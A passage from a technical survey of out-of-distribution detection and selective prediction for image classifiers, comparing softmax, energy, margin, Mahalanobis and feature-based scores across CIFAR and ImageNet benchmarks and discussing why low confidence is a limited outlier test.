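All the AUROCs are well above 0.5, so the scores do help separate outliers from source data. But a score with an AUROC of 0.88 can still miss half the outliers at the usual threshold. Far outliers are easier to detect than near ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, as expected, but slightly harder on CIFAR-100, so a dataset that looks very different to a person need not produce lower scores. AUROC and FPR@95 can also rank the scores differently. On far outliers for CIFAR-10, energy has the higher AUROC but misses ten percentage points more outliers, because FPR@95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of source images, while AUROC depends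 on all of them. Energy's miss rate there also had a standard deviation of more than five percentage points between runs.

*RankOOD* (2025) breaks down the ImageNet-200 softmax averages by outlier set. The softmax score missed 66% of the outliers in one near set and 44% in the other. Among the far sets, it missed between 26% (photographs of plants and animals) and 45% (textures). Calibrating the temperature barely changed the averages. ODIN missed about as many far outliers as the plain softmax score (34% against 35%) but more near ones (67% against 55%), so its extra step did not help on average.

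ODIN and energy did much better in a different set-up. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) also used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and tested it on six outlier sets, three of which are among OpenOOD's four far sets for CIFAR-10. The softmax score missed 58% of the outliers, energy 36% and ODIN 29%. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, switching from softmax to energy raised the miss rate on far outliers from 32% to 42%. The outlier sets and the training differ, and either could explain the reversal. Neither table supports a general claim that energy is better or worse than softmax. On ImageNet with a larger network, a ResNet-50, Hassan and colleagues found smaller differences, with softmax missing 65% of the outliers, energy 57% and ODIN 56%.

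Outlier detection results can vary considerably with the random seed. Zhan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and tested them on CIFAR-100 as near outliers and SVHN (images of house numbers) as far outliers. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the softmax score had an average AUROC of 0.861 on the near outliers, with a standard deviation of 0.005, and 0.882 on the far outliers, with a standard deviation of 0.032. On some seeds, the network labelled house numbers with high confidence although they look nothing like any CIFAR-10 class. Training with a loss that normalizes each prediction against the others in its batch raised the far AUROC to 0.943 and reduced its standard deviation to 0.013, but raised the near AUROC by only 0.009. Testing a single training run on SVHN alone could therefore be quite misleading. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, warn against the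 common practice of judging a detector from one pair of datasets.

Detectors built on vision-language models, which compare an image with written class names, show the same gap between near and far outliers. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), one such detector with CIFAR-10 as the source missed 37% of CIFAR-100 images but almost no handwritten digits.

### What a flag is worth when outliers are rare

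The share of flagged points that are outliers depends on how common outliers are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 target points are outliers and the other 950 come from the source. A threshold that accepts 95% of source points wrongly flags about 48 of them. If the detector misses 60% of the outliers, as the energy score did on CIFAR-10's near outliers, it flags the other 20. Only about 30% of the 68 or so flagged points are then outliers.

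In general, if a share π of the target consists of outliers and the detector catches a share d of them, the proportion of correct flags is

πd / (πd + 0.05(1 − π)).

With d = 0.4, the share of flags that are correct is 89% when half the target points are outliers and 7% when one in a hundred is. Even a detector that caught all 50 outliers in the example would still raise 48 false alarms, so barely half its flags would be correct.

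Few of the accepted points are outliers, mostly because outliers were rare to begin with. The detector in the example accepts about 932 points, of which 30 (3.2%) are outliers, compared with 5% before filtering. A stricter threshold that accepted 99% of source points would reduce the false alarms to about 10. It would also catch fewer outliers, and FPR@95 does not measure how many it would catch.

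### Outliers that a benchmark did not include

Most benchmarks take their outliers from a separate collection, whose images may differ from the source in style as well as content. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) instead takes them from ImageNet itself. ImageNet's validation set contains mislabelled photographs whose subjects belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked a list of doubtful images and confirmed 655 such photographs, with labels from 522 classes. These images were collected in the same way as the source data, so a detector cannot rely on a difference in style.

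The group tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. On 14 existing outlier sets, EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier, missed an average of 21% of outliers with the best detector for each set, but on the new images its best detector missed 65%. Among the plain scores, the softmax missed 71%, the maximum logit 68% and energy 67%. On a ResNet-50, these three scores missed between 86% and 89%. A detector that accepted 95% of images at random would miss 95% of outliers.

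With 655 images, the margin of error is below four percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. Errors in the older benchmarks do not explain it either. Many of their "outliers" show an ImageNet class, and the benchmarks penalize a detector for correctly accepting them. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used cleaned samples of 11 of the older sets, EVA02-L's average miss rate fell from 23% to 12%, which widens the gap.

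An average over the tested outlier types does not limit the miss rate for another type. A detector could miss 20% of every type in a benchmark and all of a type outside it. A confidence interval does not help, because it covers further images of the kinds already sampled. The average also does not predict performance on a target, even one that contains only the tested types, because benchmark designers chose the mixture of datasets and the target may have a different one.

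Training on examples of outliers has the same problem. In outlier exposure, the network learns to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on sample outliers. Wan and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-100, using sample photographs from Tiny ImageNet whose classes did not appear in the test sets. The miss rate fell from 55% to 31% on near outliers, which are also small photographs of objects, but only from 59% to 55% on far outliers.

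Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which can be given a list of names for things that are not in ImageNet along with the names of the ImageNet classes. The model then flags an image as an outlier if it matches the non-ImageNet list better. With names suggested by a language model, the best system missed about 51% of the new outliers, and with the true names of the 522 outlier classes, it missed 6%. The system could therefore distinguish most of these outliers, but only with information that nobody would have in advance. The group also tested the margin, without the extra names, on eight of these models, and it was not the best of the seven output-based scores on any of them.

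### Why unfamiliar inputs get lower scores

One explanation is the familiarity hypothesis, which *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) attributes to Dietterich and Guyer. It holds that an outlier gets a low score mainly because features of the known classes are missing, not because the network detects anything new. For instance, a photograph of an aeroplane only weakly activates the features that respond to fur and ears, so the logits for "cat" and "dog" are both low.

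The main experiment behind the hypothesis used a classifier trained on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and images of seven kinds it had not learned, including cats and buses. Blurring the object in each image showed which features responded to the object rather than the background. On the unknown objects, nearly all the variation in the highest logit came from features that normally support a known class. The less these features activated, the more clearly the image stood out as an outlier. In a second experiment, the known objects were blurred and the unknown ones left sharp. The AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing, so hiding a familiar object can be enough to make it look like an outlier.

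The hypothesis would be doubtful if hiding familiar objects left their scores unchanged, or if features that respond to new objects accounted for most of the drop. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* offers further support, since it found that outliers sharing more features with the source were harder to detect. With a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise. This finding is weaker evidence because almost any theory of outlier detection would predict it.

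A more specific prediction has had mixed results. If outliers stand out only because they lack familiar features, the highest logit should detect them better than the Mahalanobis distance, which also uses features irrelevant to the predicted class. It did so easily in the original experiments, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.60 on CIFAR-10 with six known classes. But on Rozumnyi and colleagues' new outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC for five of the eight classifiers. All five were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, so they may well have features for things that their final labels leave out.

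Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, challenge the familiarity hypothesis more directly by proposing an "attenuation hypothesis". They argue that the last layer's small weights suppress features that do not help to tell the known classes apart, including some that would have helped to identify unknown ones. A detector that used the features from both before and after this weighting outperformed earlier methods, and removing either part made it worse. The familiarity hypothesis may therefore hold for the logits but not for the network as a whole, which fits the earlier argument that features can change without changing the logits.

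Kang and colleagues offer a different kind of explanation. They found that a classifier's outputs drift towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, they trained a small model to tell the two apart. The model's average probability for the correct answer is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it can always separate them. They then measured how far the classifier's output probabilities were from the constant, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Across five training runs, the outputs tended to be closer to the constant on test sets that were easier to tell from the training data.

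Kang and colleagues tested networks that predict a number together with a standard deviation, and found that the predicted standard deviation grew as the inputs became stranger. This is what the best constant answer requires, and it counts against the simpler explanation that strange inputs just produce smaller outputs.

A shift that moves outputs away from the constant as it gets stronger would be evidence against the drift. Inputs designed to fool the network do this, and the theorem on ReLU networks guarantees it far enough out along almost any ray. The CIFAR-100 results are also hard to reconcile with the drift if digits and house numbers are less like that network's training data than CIFAR-10 photographs are. The experiments mainly concern covariate-shifted points, such as noisy photographs and sketches of known objects. If the drift lowers the margin on a sketch of a dog that the classifier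 labels correctly, the low margin is a false alarm about the label, even though the sketch is unusual.

Vaze and colleagues tested whether the quality of the classifier was the cause. They trained a small network in three ways on several datasets, each time holding out some classes as outliers. The network's accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with its AUROC on the held-out ones. Across different architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for new classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within a single family, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99. When they raised accuracy on the known classes through longer training, more varied images and other changes, outlier detection improved too. With these changes and the maximum logit score, a standard classifier achieved the best results on four of six benchmarks.

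They argue on theoretical grounds that more accurate networks should also be better calibrated, meaning that predictions with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Low confidence would then be a better warning. But calibration in this sense describes only source points, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be confident about an outlier such as an aeroplane. The argument makes the correlation plausible but doesn't show that it must hold.

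Some classifiers are more accurate than others but no better at detecting outliers, which counts against a link between accuracy and outlier detection. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, did not fit the trend, although its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results include a clearer case. EVA02-L labels 91.5% of ImageNet images correctly and the ResNet-50 84.9%, yet their maximum logits have almost the same AUROC on the new outliers, 0.720 and 0.718. EVA02-L did do better with scores based on features, where its best AUROC was 0.842 and the ResNet-50's was 0.742.

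New classes that closely resemble known ones are difficult on any of these accounts. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a classifier's tendency to confuse such classes with known ones at high confidence. A wolf has nearly all the features of a dog, so a classifier of cats and dogs may give it as wide a margin as it gives a dog.

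## Experiments that show where low confidence fails as an outlier test

A classifier that gives a wolf as wide a margin as a dog illustrates a more general problem. Li and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect a classifier trained only on source data to recognize outliers, because its scores measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Low confidence indicates doubt about which known class applies, which they call label uncertainty. An outlier test needs outlier uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether the input comes from the source. They think the two differ so much that no better score, larger network or extra training step will fix the method.

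### Label uncertainty and outlier uncertainty

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise. Suppose a share π of target points are outliers, and let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of source points and outliers at the input x. The probability that x is an outlier is

πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

The softmax estimates the probability of each class if x comes from the source, not the probability that x is an outlier. Suppose half of all inputs are outliers (π = ½), and take a photograph of a cat and a dog side by side, where the source density p is 20 times the outlier density q. The photograph is an outlier with probability 1/21, or about 5%, yet a good classifier gives each animal about half the probability, so the margin is close to zero. For a photograph of an aeroplane, q might be 1,000 times p, which makes it an outlier with probability 99.9%, but the classifier may still be 99% confident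 that it shows a cat.

Training on source data never involves q, so the classifier would be exactly the same if the outliers were violins instead of aeroplanes, although the correct outlier probabilities would change. This part of the argument is conceptual, and no experiment could overturn it. Low confidence could still be a useful test if it tends to occur with outliers, just as doctors use thermometers to check for infection because high temperature and infection tend to occur together. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the outliers.

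### Source images with low confidence

Many ImageNet photographs show more than one of its thousand classes, for example a laptop on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find photographs with several valid labels, then tested how well five networks' logits could distinguish them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the thousand. The networks ranged from a ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on 142 million images. Scores computed from the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

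The margin seems especially unreliable as an outlier test when a photograph has two correct labels. Both logits should then be high, say (14, 13.5, 2), which gives a margin of 0.5 no matter how familiar the photograph is.

The AUROC of 0.6 applies only to ImageNet photographs with several labels, not to the whole source. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured a broader version of the effect on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they were trained. The softmax score separated outliers from correctly classified source images with an average AUROC of 0.907, and from misclassified source images with an average of 0.677. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by each group's share of the source, so a network with 76% accuracy would get about 0.85.

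GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, doesn't have this weakness and had an AUROC of 0.897 on both groups. However, it was no better than chance at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones (0.50), while the softmax scored 0.85. The softmax is useful for catching errors because of the same sensitivity that makes it a worse outlier test.

Wrong labels in the training data make the overlap worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that low-confidence mistakes on source images had energy scores in the same range as outliers. These mistakes made up 93% of all mistakes on source images in the paper's pooled results.

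### Outliers with high confidence

Li and colleagues demonstrated the opposite failure in a small example. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network classified many of the dogs as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence had nearly the same distribution on dogs as on real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two.

They found a similar case with networks trained on ImageNet. On the "striped" class of Textures, a collection of surface patterns, every logit-based score detected outliers about as well as guessing. This is one class out of 47, so it proves that such outliers exist but not that they are common.

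A larger comparison covers 14 networks and three outlier sets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist (photographs of plants). At the threshold that accepts 95% of source images, the softmax score missed on average 66.5% of outliers, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy each missed on average more than 60%. The miss rates for four of the networks follow.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, softmax | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
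|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

The average depends heavily on which networks and outliers it includes. With the largest network and the maximum logit, the test detects most of the outliers in both sets, but it misses a third of the textures.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of source examples. Logit-based scores missed 95% to 96% of the outliers from SNLI, a dataset built on image captions. The threshold also accepted 95% of source examples, so the scores did no better than guessing. On QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles, the scores missed 83% to 88% according to the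 paper's table, but more than 92% according to its text.

The SNLI result is weaker evidence against using low confidence as an outlier test than it first appears. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its examples are covariate-shifted points that the model may well label correctly. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, accepting them could be the right decision. Li and colleagues make the related point that engineers design networks to keep the same prediction when an object is moved or blurred, and a network that does this perfectly cannot reveal the change through its predictions.

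### What an oracle can find in the features

Logits may discard information that the features still contain, as the null-space argument showed. To measure how much the features contain, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate source features from outlier features using examples of both, then tested it on new examples from the same two groups. A real detector has no outlier examples to train on, so the oracle's AUROC is an estimate of the best that any feature-based detector could do.

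They used it to divide up the errors of the Mahalanobis distance. Let M be the AUROC of the ordinary distance and O that of the oracle. Let M* be the AUROC of the distance when it uses only a few principal components of the features (directions in which they vary most), with the number of components chosen to suit the outliers. Then

1 − M = (1 − O) + (M* − M) + (O − M*).

The first term is the error from indistinguishable features, which Li and colleagues call irreducible. The second is the error from irrelevant features, which add noise to the distance. The third is the remaining error. For instance, if M is 0.80, M* is 0.90 and O is 0.94, the total error of 0.20 consists of 0.06 from indistinguishable features, 0.10 from irrelevant ones and 0.04 from other causes.

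On four ImageNet networks, choosing the right components improved the distance by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and plants.

Li and colleagues demonstrated indistinguishable features in a small network, a ResNet-18 that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs as outliers gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

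Source and outlier features overlap less in larger networks, but the oracle still had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD with the features of DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Calling this error "irreducible" is a little too strong, because the oracle is linear. If source features lay around 0 on a line and outliers lay at −10 and 10, no linear rule would do well, but the distance from 0 would separate them perfectly. The oracle's error corresponds to an AUROC just under 0.95, which is high for near outliers. In a network of this size, most of an ordinary detector's error comes from not knowing which features to use.

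Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested how much of such an oracle's success comes from knowing the particular outliers. They fitted linear classifiers to the features of 11 ImageNet networks, using five outlier sets. Classifiers trained on half of an outlier set and tested on the other half had an average AUROC of 0.989. (A small neural network reached 0.991, so the restriction to linear rules mattered little there.) When the linear classifiers were trained on the other four sets instead, the average fell to 0.917. A distance-based score that used no outliers reached 0.891. On CIFAR-100, the linear classifiers' average fell from 0.945 to 0.747 when they were trained on the other outlier sets, which was below the distance-based score's 0.808.

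The drop occurs because different outlier sets lie in different directions from the source data. The average feature of an outlier set lies at a distance d from the average source feature, measured relative to the usual spread of the features. A linear classifier fitted to that set projects features onto the line between the two averages, which gives a separation of d. A classifier fitted to other sets projects features onto the average direction of those sets, at an angle θ to that line, which gives a separation of only d cos θ. If the features are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the ImageNet networks, d averaged 3.55 and cos θ about 0.49, which gives AUROCs of 0.99 for the first classifier and 0.89 for the second, close to the measured values.

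Lee and Kang's result supports the claim that which features are useful depends on the outliers. It also suggests that a cleverer method could not close most of the gap between a detector and an oracle, because doing so requires already having the outliers.

*Decodable but Not Detectable*, which discusses Li and colleagues, reports a similar gap for images, documents and text. In 19 settings, a linear classifier with access to the outliers had an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without that access matched it.

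### Attempts to repair the test

Combining features and logits helps only if the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a normalized Mahalanobis score to a normalized softmax score. The sum improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was no more consistent. If a network gives an image of a dog the features of a cat, it also gives it the logits of a cat, so both scores are wrong and adding them doesn't correct the error.

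Outlier exposure instead changes training by adding a term to the usual loss on source data. The term is α times the cross-entropy between the network's output on sample outliers and equal probabilities for all classes. With ten classes, this cross-entropy is ln 10, about 2.30, when the output is uniform, and about 4.15 when the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each.

Li and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5 and three random seeds. Detection improved on most of the six new-class sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the small photographs used as sample outliers. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on covariate-shifted images, which were photographs of the same classes from other collections and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Accuracy also fell on ordinary source images.

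That could add more errors than it removes. Suppose 1,000 target points include 300 covariate-shifted points and 50 outliers. Losing ten points of accuracy on the shifted points adds 30 errors. If the miss rate on outliers fell from 55% to 31%, as it did for near outliers in Wan and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, the classifier would accept only 12 fewer outliers, although the threshold would also reject some of the 30 new errors. The loss of accuracy may not be inevitable, since giving every class equal probability on aeroplanes does not by itself require worse predictions on foggy dogs. Li and colleagues tested one network and one value of α, so the loss could be quite different with others.

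A more direct fix is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the rest of CIFAR-100. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer in meaning to the known classes. The extra class is in effect a trained oracle, and it also depends on the outliers it was trained on.

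Bayesian methods and ensembles try to separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the data (a photograph may show both a cat and a dog), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. They measure epistemic uncertainty by how much plausible models disagree, and an outlier should produce disagreement. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited source data only one model would remain plausible, so outliers would still exist but produce no disagreement. In their experiment, they put a Bayesian last layer on the features of a ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, outlier detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary single model.

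The objection holds when source features vary at least slightly in every direction, as they probably do in most trained networks, because more source data then eventually determine every parameter. It fails if a feature is always zero for cats and dogs. More cat and dog data can't determine that feature's weight, so plausible models will still give different predictions for an aeroplane with a large value of the feature.

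Scale helps more than the other remedies. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that the softmax score's AUROC rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more and depended on the pretraining data. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, improved sharply on ImageNet-OOD with almost no change in accuracy. However, ImageNet-OOD takes its photographs from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already been trained on the classes that were supposed to be unknown.

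Making a network more accurate without making it larger may not improve outlier detection at all. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks and found that accuracy and outlier detection had a rank correlation of 0.38 among networks up to 76% accurate, the standard network's accuracy, and −0.08 among more accurate ones. Vaze and colleagues found strong correlations partly because they compared networks of different sizes and designs.

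Bayes' rule requires the ratio q(x)/p(x) of the outlier density to the source density. Generative models estimate p(x), which seems closer to what an outlier test needs but does not determine the ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which source points are normally distributed with mean 0 and outliers with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Scoring points by the true source density flags those far from 0 on either side and gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, ranks points as more outlying the further right they are and gets 0.92, the best possible.

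Real networks gave similar results. As Li and colleagues worsened the fit of a density model to ResNet-50 features of the source data, its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, was trained on ImageNet and detected plants fairly well but failed on textures. Zhang and Wischik defend the likelihood ratio as the principled score in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, but computing it requires some model of the outliers.

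### Results that depend on the outliers and on the goal

Miss rates were much lower in other experiments on the same kinds of outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that with EVA02-L and the best of 21 detectors for each set, only 1.2% of iNaturalist's plants and 19% of ImageNet-OOD got past the threshold. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because choosing the best detector for each set requires knowing the outliers, and EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K. Still, broad pretraining makes a network more likely to have useful features for the inputs it later receives, and Li and colleagues recommend it to anyone who has to use a classifier to detect outliers.

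How well a detector finds outliers depends on their style as well as their class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a dataset of new classes with little change in style. They found that modern detectors were better at detecting drawings and other renderings of known ImageNet classes than photographs of new classes, even when the images were about equally far from ImageNet. Detectors also reacted strongly to changes of style when applied to untrained networks with random weights. A benchmark whose outliers differ in style can therefore make a detector look better at recognizing new classes than it is.

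Mistakes in a benchmark can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a leak in which the "outlier" class was also in the training data. The AUROC on documents was 0.326, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Removing the class from the training data and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911.

Even with a clean benchmark, someone has to decide what counts as an outlier. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare this decision to the paradox of the heap, where no single grain makes the difference between a heap and a few grains. They sort test images by degree of shift instead of dividing them into two groups.

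The numbers in Li and colleagues' experiments depend on the networks, scores and outliers they chose. The distinction between label uncertainty and outlier uncertainty doesn't depend on those choices, nor does the point that source data alone cannot identify the features that will matter (a later section covers the formal version). Their verdict that the whole enterprise is misconceived is a stronger claim, and it is fair if the goal is to recognize any kind of outlier. But many users want fewer wrong answers, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that one should judge a monitoring system by the incorrect predictions it discards, a standard by which a poor outlier detector can be useful.

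In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, the detectors were on average hardly better than guessing at separating source materials from outliers. But the model's error usually fell when it abstained on the materials with the most anomalous scores. On a scale where 0 means abstaining at random and 1 means always abstaining on the worst errors first, every detector had a positive median, and the weakest averaged 0.14.

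A detector can fail to separate outliers from source materials and still identify most errors. Suppose 20% of each group is hard to predict, and the detector gives those cases low scores. The two groups then have the same distribution of scores, so the AUROC is 0.5, but rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth removes most of the errors.

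## Experiments on rejecting wrong predictions under shift

To test how well a score rejects errors, researchers run a classifier on labelled target data, rank the predictions by score and check whether the wrong ones rank lowest. The data can mix source, covariate-shifted and new-class points, because only the correctness of each prediction counts.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve summarizes the curve in one number, and a smaller area is better. *ShiftGuard* gives a method for finite test sets that accepts predictions one by one, starting with the highest score, records the error rate among the accepted predictions after each step, and averages these rates.

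If five predictions, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the successive error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the area is 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both mistakes last and have an area of 0.13. A random ranking has an average area of 0.4, which is the classifier's error rate when it never abstains.

Confident mistakes, which are near the top of the ranking, add the most to the area because they remain among the accepted predictions at every later step. Among five predictions, a mistake in first place adds 0.457 to the area, while one in last place adds only 0.04.

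The area under the risk-coverage curve also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a fair comparison of scores must use the same classifier. To compare across classifiers, researchers subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give, which leaves an excess area of 0.067 in the example. They often multiply the area by 100, so an area of 5 means that the selective risk averages 5% over all coverages.

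### Scale sensitivity

Liang and colleagues' first argument for the margin is that it ranks inputs in the same order at any scale of the logits, unlike the maximum softmax probability. For example, an input with logits (2, 1, −5) has a higher maximum softmax probability than one with logits (2, 0.8, 0.8), 0.73 against 0.62. Multiplying all the logits by 10 reverses the order, giving 0.99995 for the first input and 0.99999 for the second. The second input has the larger margin at both scales, 1.2 against 1 before the multiplication and 12 against 10 after it.

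Multiplying the logits by a positive constant doesn't change the classifier's predictions or accuracy, but it does change the area under its risk-coverage curve. Liang and colleagues find this disturbing because rescaling the logits could make a softmax score look better or worse, and no scale is the natural one.

The margin bounds the maximum softmax probability, which limits how far the two scores can disagree. With K classes and logits multiplied by λ, a margin of m keeps this probability between 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−λm)) and 1/(1 + e^(−λm)). If the margins of two inputs differ by d, both scores rank the inputs in the same order whenever λd exceeds ln(K − 1). In the example, K is 3 and d is 0.2, so the rankings agree for any λ above about 3.5. With ImageNet's thousand classes and unscaled logits (λ = 1), the rankings can disagree only for inputs whose margins differ by less than about 6.9.

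Liang and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, the ranking of inputs by any of three softmax scores approaches their ranking by margin, provided that no input has tied logits. The three scores are the maximum probability, the entropy and a score based on the sum of the squared probabilities.

If the softmax probabilities are correct, ranking by the largest one is optimal under Chow's rule, so the margin can at best match it. The margin has the advantage when the scale is wrong, an error an engineer may not notice.

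### A toy problem with four classes

Liang and colleagues compared the rejection patterns of the margin and the softmax using four classes in a plane. Each class is a Gaussian cloud with variance 0.15 in each coordinate, centred on one of the points (±0.71, ±0.71). The best classifier assigns one quadrant to each class, and its logits are the dot products of the input with the four centres. The margin equals √2 times the distance to the nearer axis. A margin threshold rejects a strip along each boundary, whereas the softmax mainly rejects points near the origin, where all four classes meet.

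Margin ranks the points (2, 0.05) and (0.3, 0.3) correctly by the classifier's chance of being right, but maximum softmax probability reverses them. The first point lies almost on a boundary, and the classifier has a 62% chance of being right about it. The second is nearer the origin but further from any boundary, and the classifier has an 89% chance. Their margins are 0.07 and 0.42, and their maximum softmax probabilities are 0.49 and 0.37.

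The softmax performs poorly here because the logits are too small. Multiplying them by 1/0.15, or about 6.7, would make the softmax equal the true class probabilities, and no score could then beat it on these data. But Liang and colleagues plotted factors only up to 4. The toy problem is therefore good evidence that badly scaled logits can make the softmax perform poorly, but not that margins are better in general.

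Liang and colleagues then shifted the data by adding random noise to each coordinate. With noise of up to 0.5 in either direction, the margin still gave the best risk-coverage curve. With noise of up to 2, it no longer had an advantage at high coverage. The class centres lie 0.71 from the nearest boundary, so the smaller noise cannot move a point from the centre of its class into another quadrant. The larger noise often does, and a point that lands deep inside the wrong quadrant is misclassified with a wide margin. Liang and colleagues consider the larger shift less important because nobody would deploy a classifier that made so many errors, although such a shift can also occur after deployment.

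### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used EVA, a large image network that labels 88.76% of ImageNet test images correctly. The covariate-shifted points were the same images with 19 kinds of corruption at medium severity, and the new-class points were natural photographs from OpenImage-O, whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's. The table gives the areas multiplied by 100. Its last column averages the selective risk only over coverages up to 10%, where the classifier keeps only its most confident predictions.

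| Score | Source only | Source and covariate-shifted | Source and new-class | All three | All three, coverage up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 | 5.43 | 0.34 |
| Geometric margin | 2.43 | 4.78 | 11.6 | 5.43 | 0.48 |
| Softmax | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 | 6.56 | 5.21 |
| Maximum logit | 4.57 | 7.64 | 14.9 | 8.33 | 9.53 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 11.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 14.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.58 | 6.78 | 10.8 | 7.16 | 1.24 |
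| ViM | 8.31 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 5.35 |

The two margins have the smallest areas under the curve on the full mixture, and their advantage is greatest at low coverage. Among the predictions with the widest margins, about one in 300 is wrong, compared with one in 19 among those with the highest softmax probability. The energy score does worse on its most confident predictions than on average. The low-coverage part of the curve matters most for a hospital that wants a system to answer only when it is almost certainly right.

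However, the result on the full mixture is weak evidence about images from new classes, which make up under 2% of it. The mixture contains 17,256 of them, along with 950,000 corrupted images and 50,000 source images. In the mixture of only source and new-class images, 26% are from new classes, and the nearest-neighbour score, which measures the distance to training points, has a smaller area than the margin. Most of the margin's area in that mixture is unavoidable, because 34% of predictions are wrong and even a perfect ranking would have an area of 6.6.

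The order of two scores can thus depend on the mixture. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC on corruption benchmarks, which pool corruptions in fixed proportions that a deployed camera does not encounter.

The margin's lead over the softmax also appears without shifted data. Its area is 29% smaller than the softmax's on source images alone, 20% smaller with the corrupted images added, and 7% smaller with the new-class images added instead. The margin seems to help mainly by ranking EVA's ordinary mistakes better.

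On three other ImageNet networks, the margin and the softmax have closer areas for the full mixture. The margin's area is 8.88 and the softmax's is 9.26 on ConvNeXt, compared with 10.2 and 11.0 on ResNeXt, and 10.6 and 10.5 on VOLO. At coverages up to 10%, the margin is clearly better on all three networks, with average risks between 0.34% and 0.68%, compared with 1.86% to 5.36% for the softmax.

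Liang and colleagues also compared the scores with SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to abstain. On CIFAR-10 the margin score did about as well as SelectiveNet's learned score, and on ImageNet both the margin and softmax scores did better.

### Wildlife cameras and product reviews

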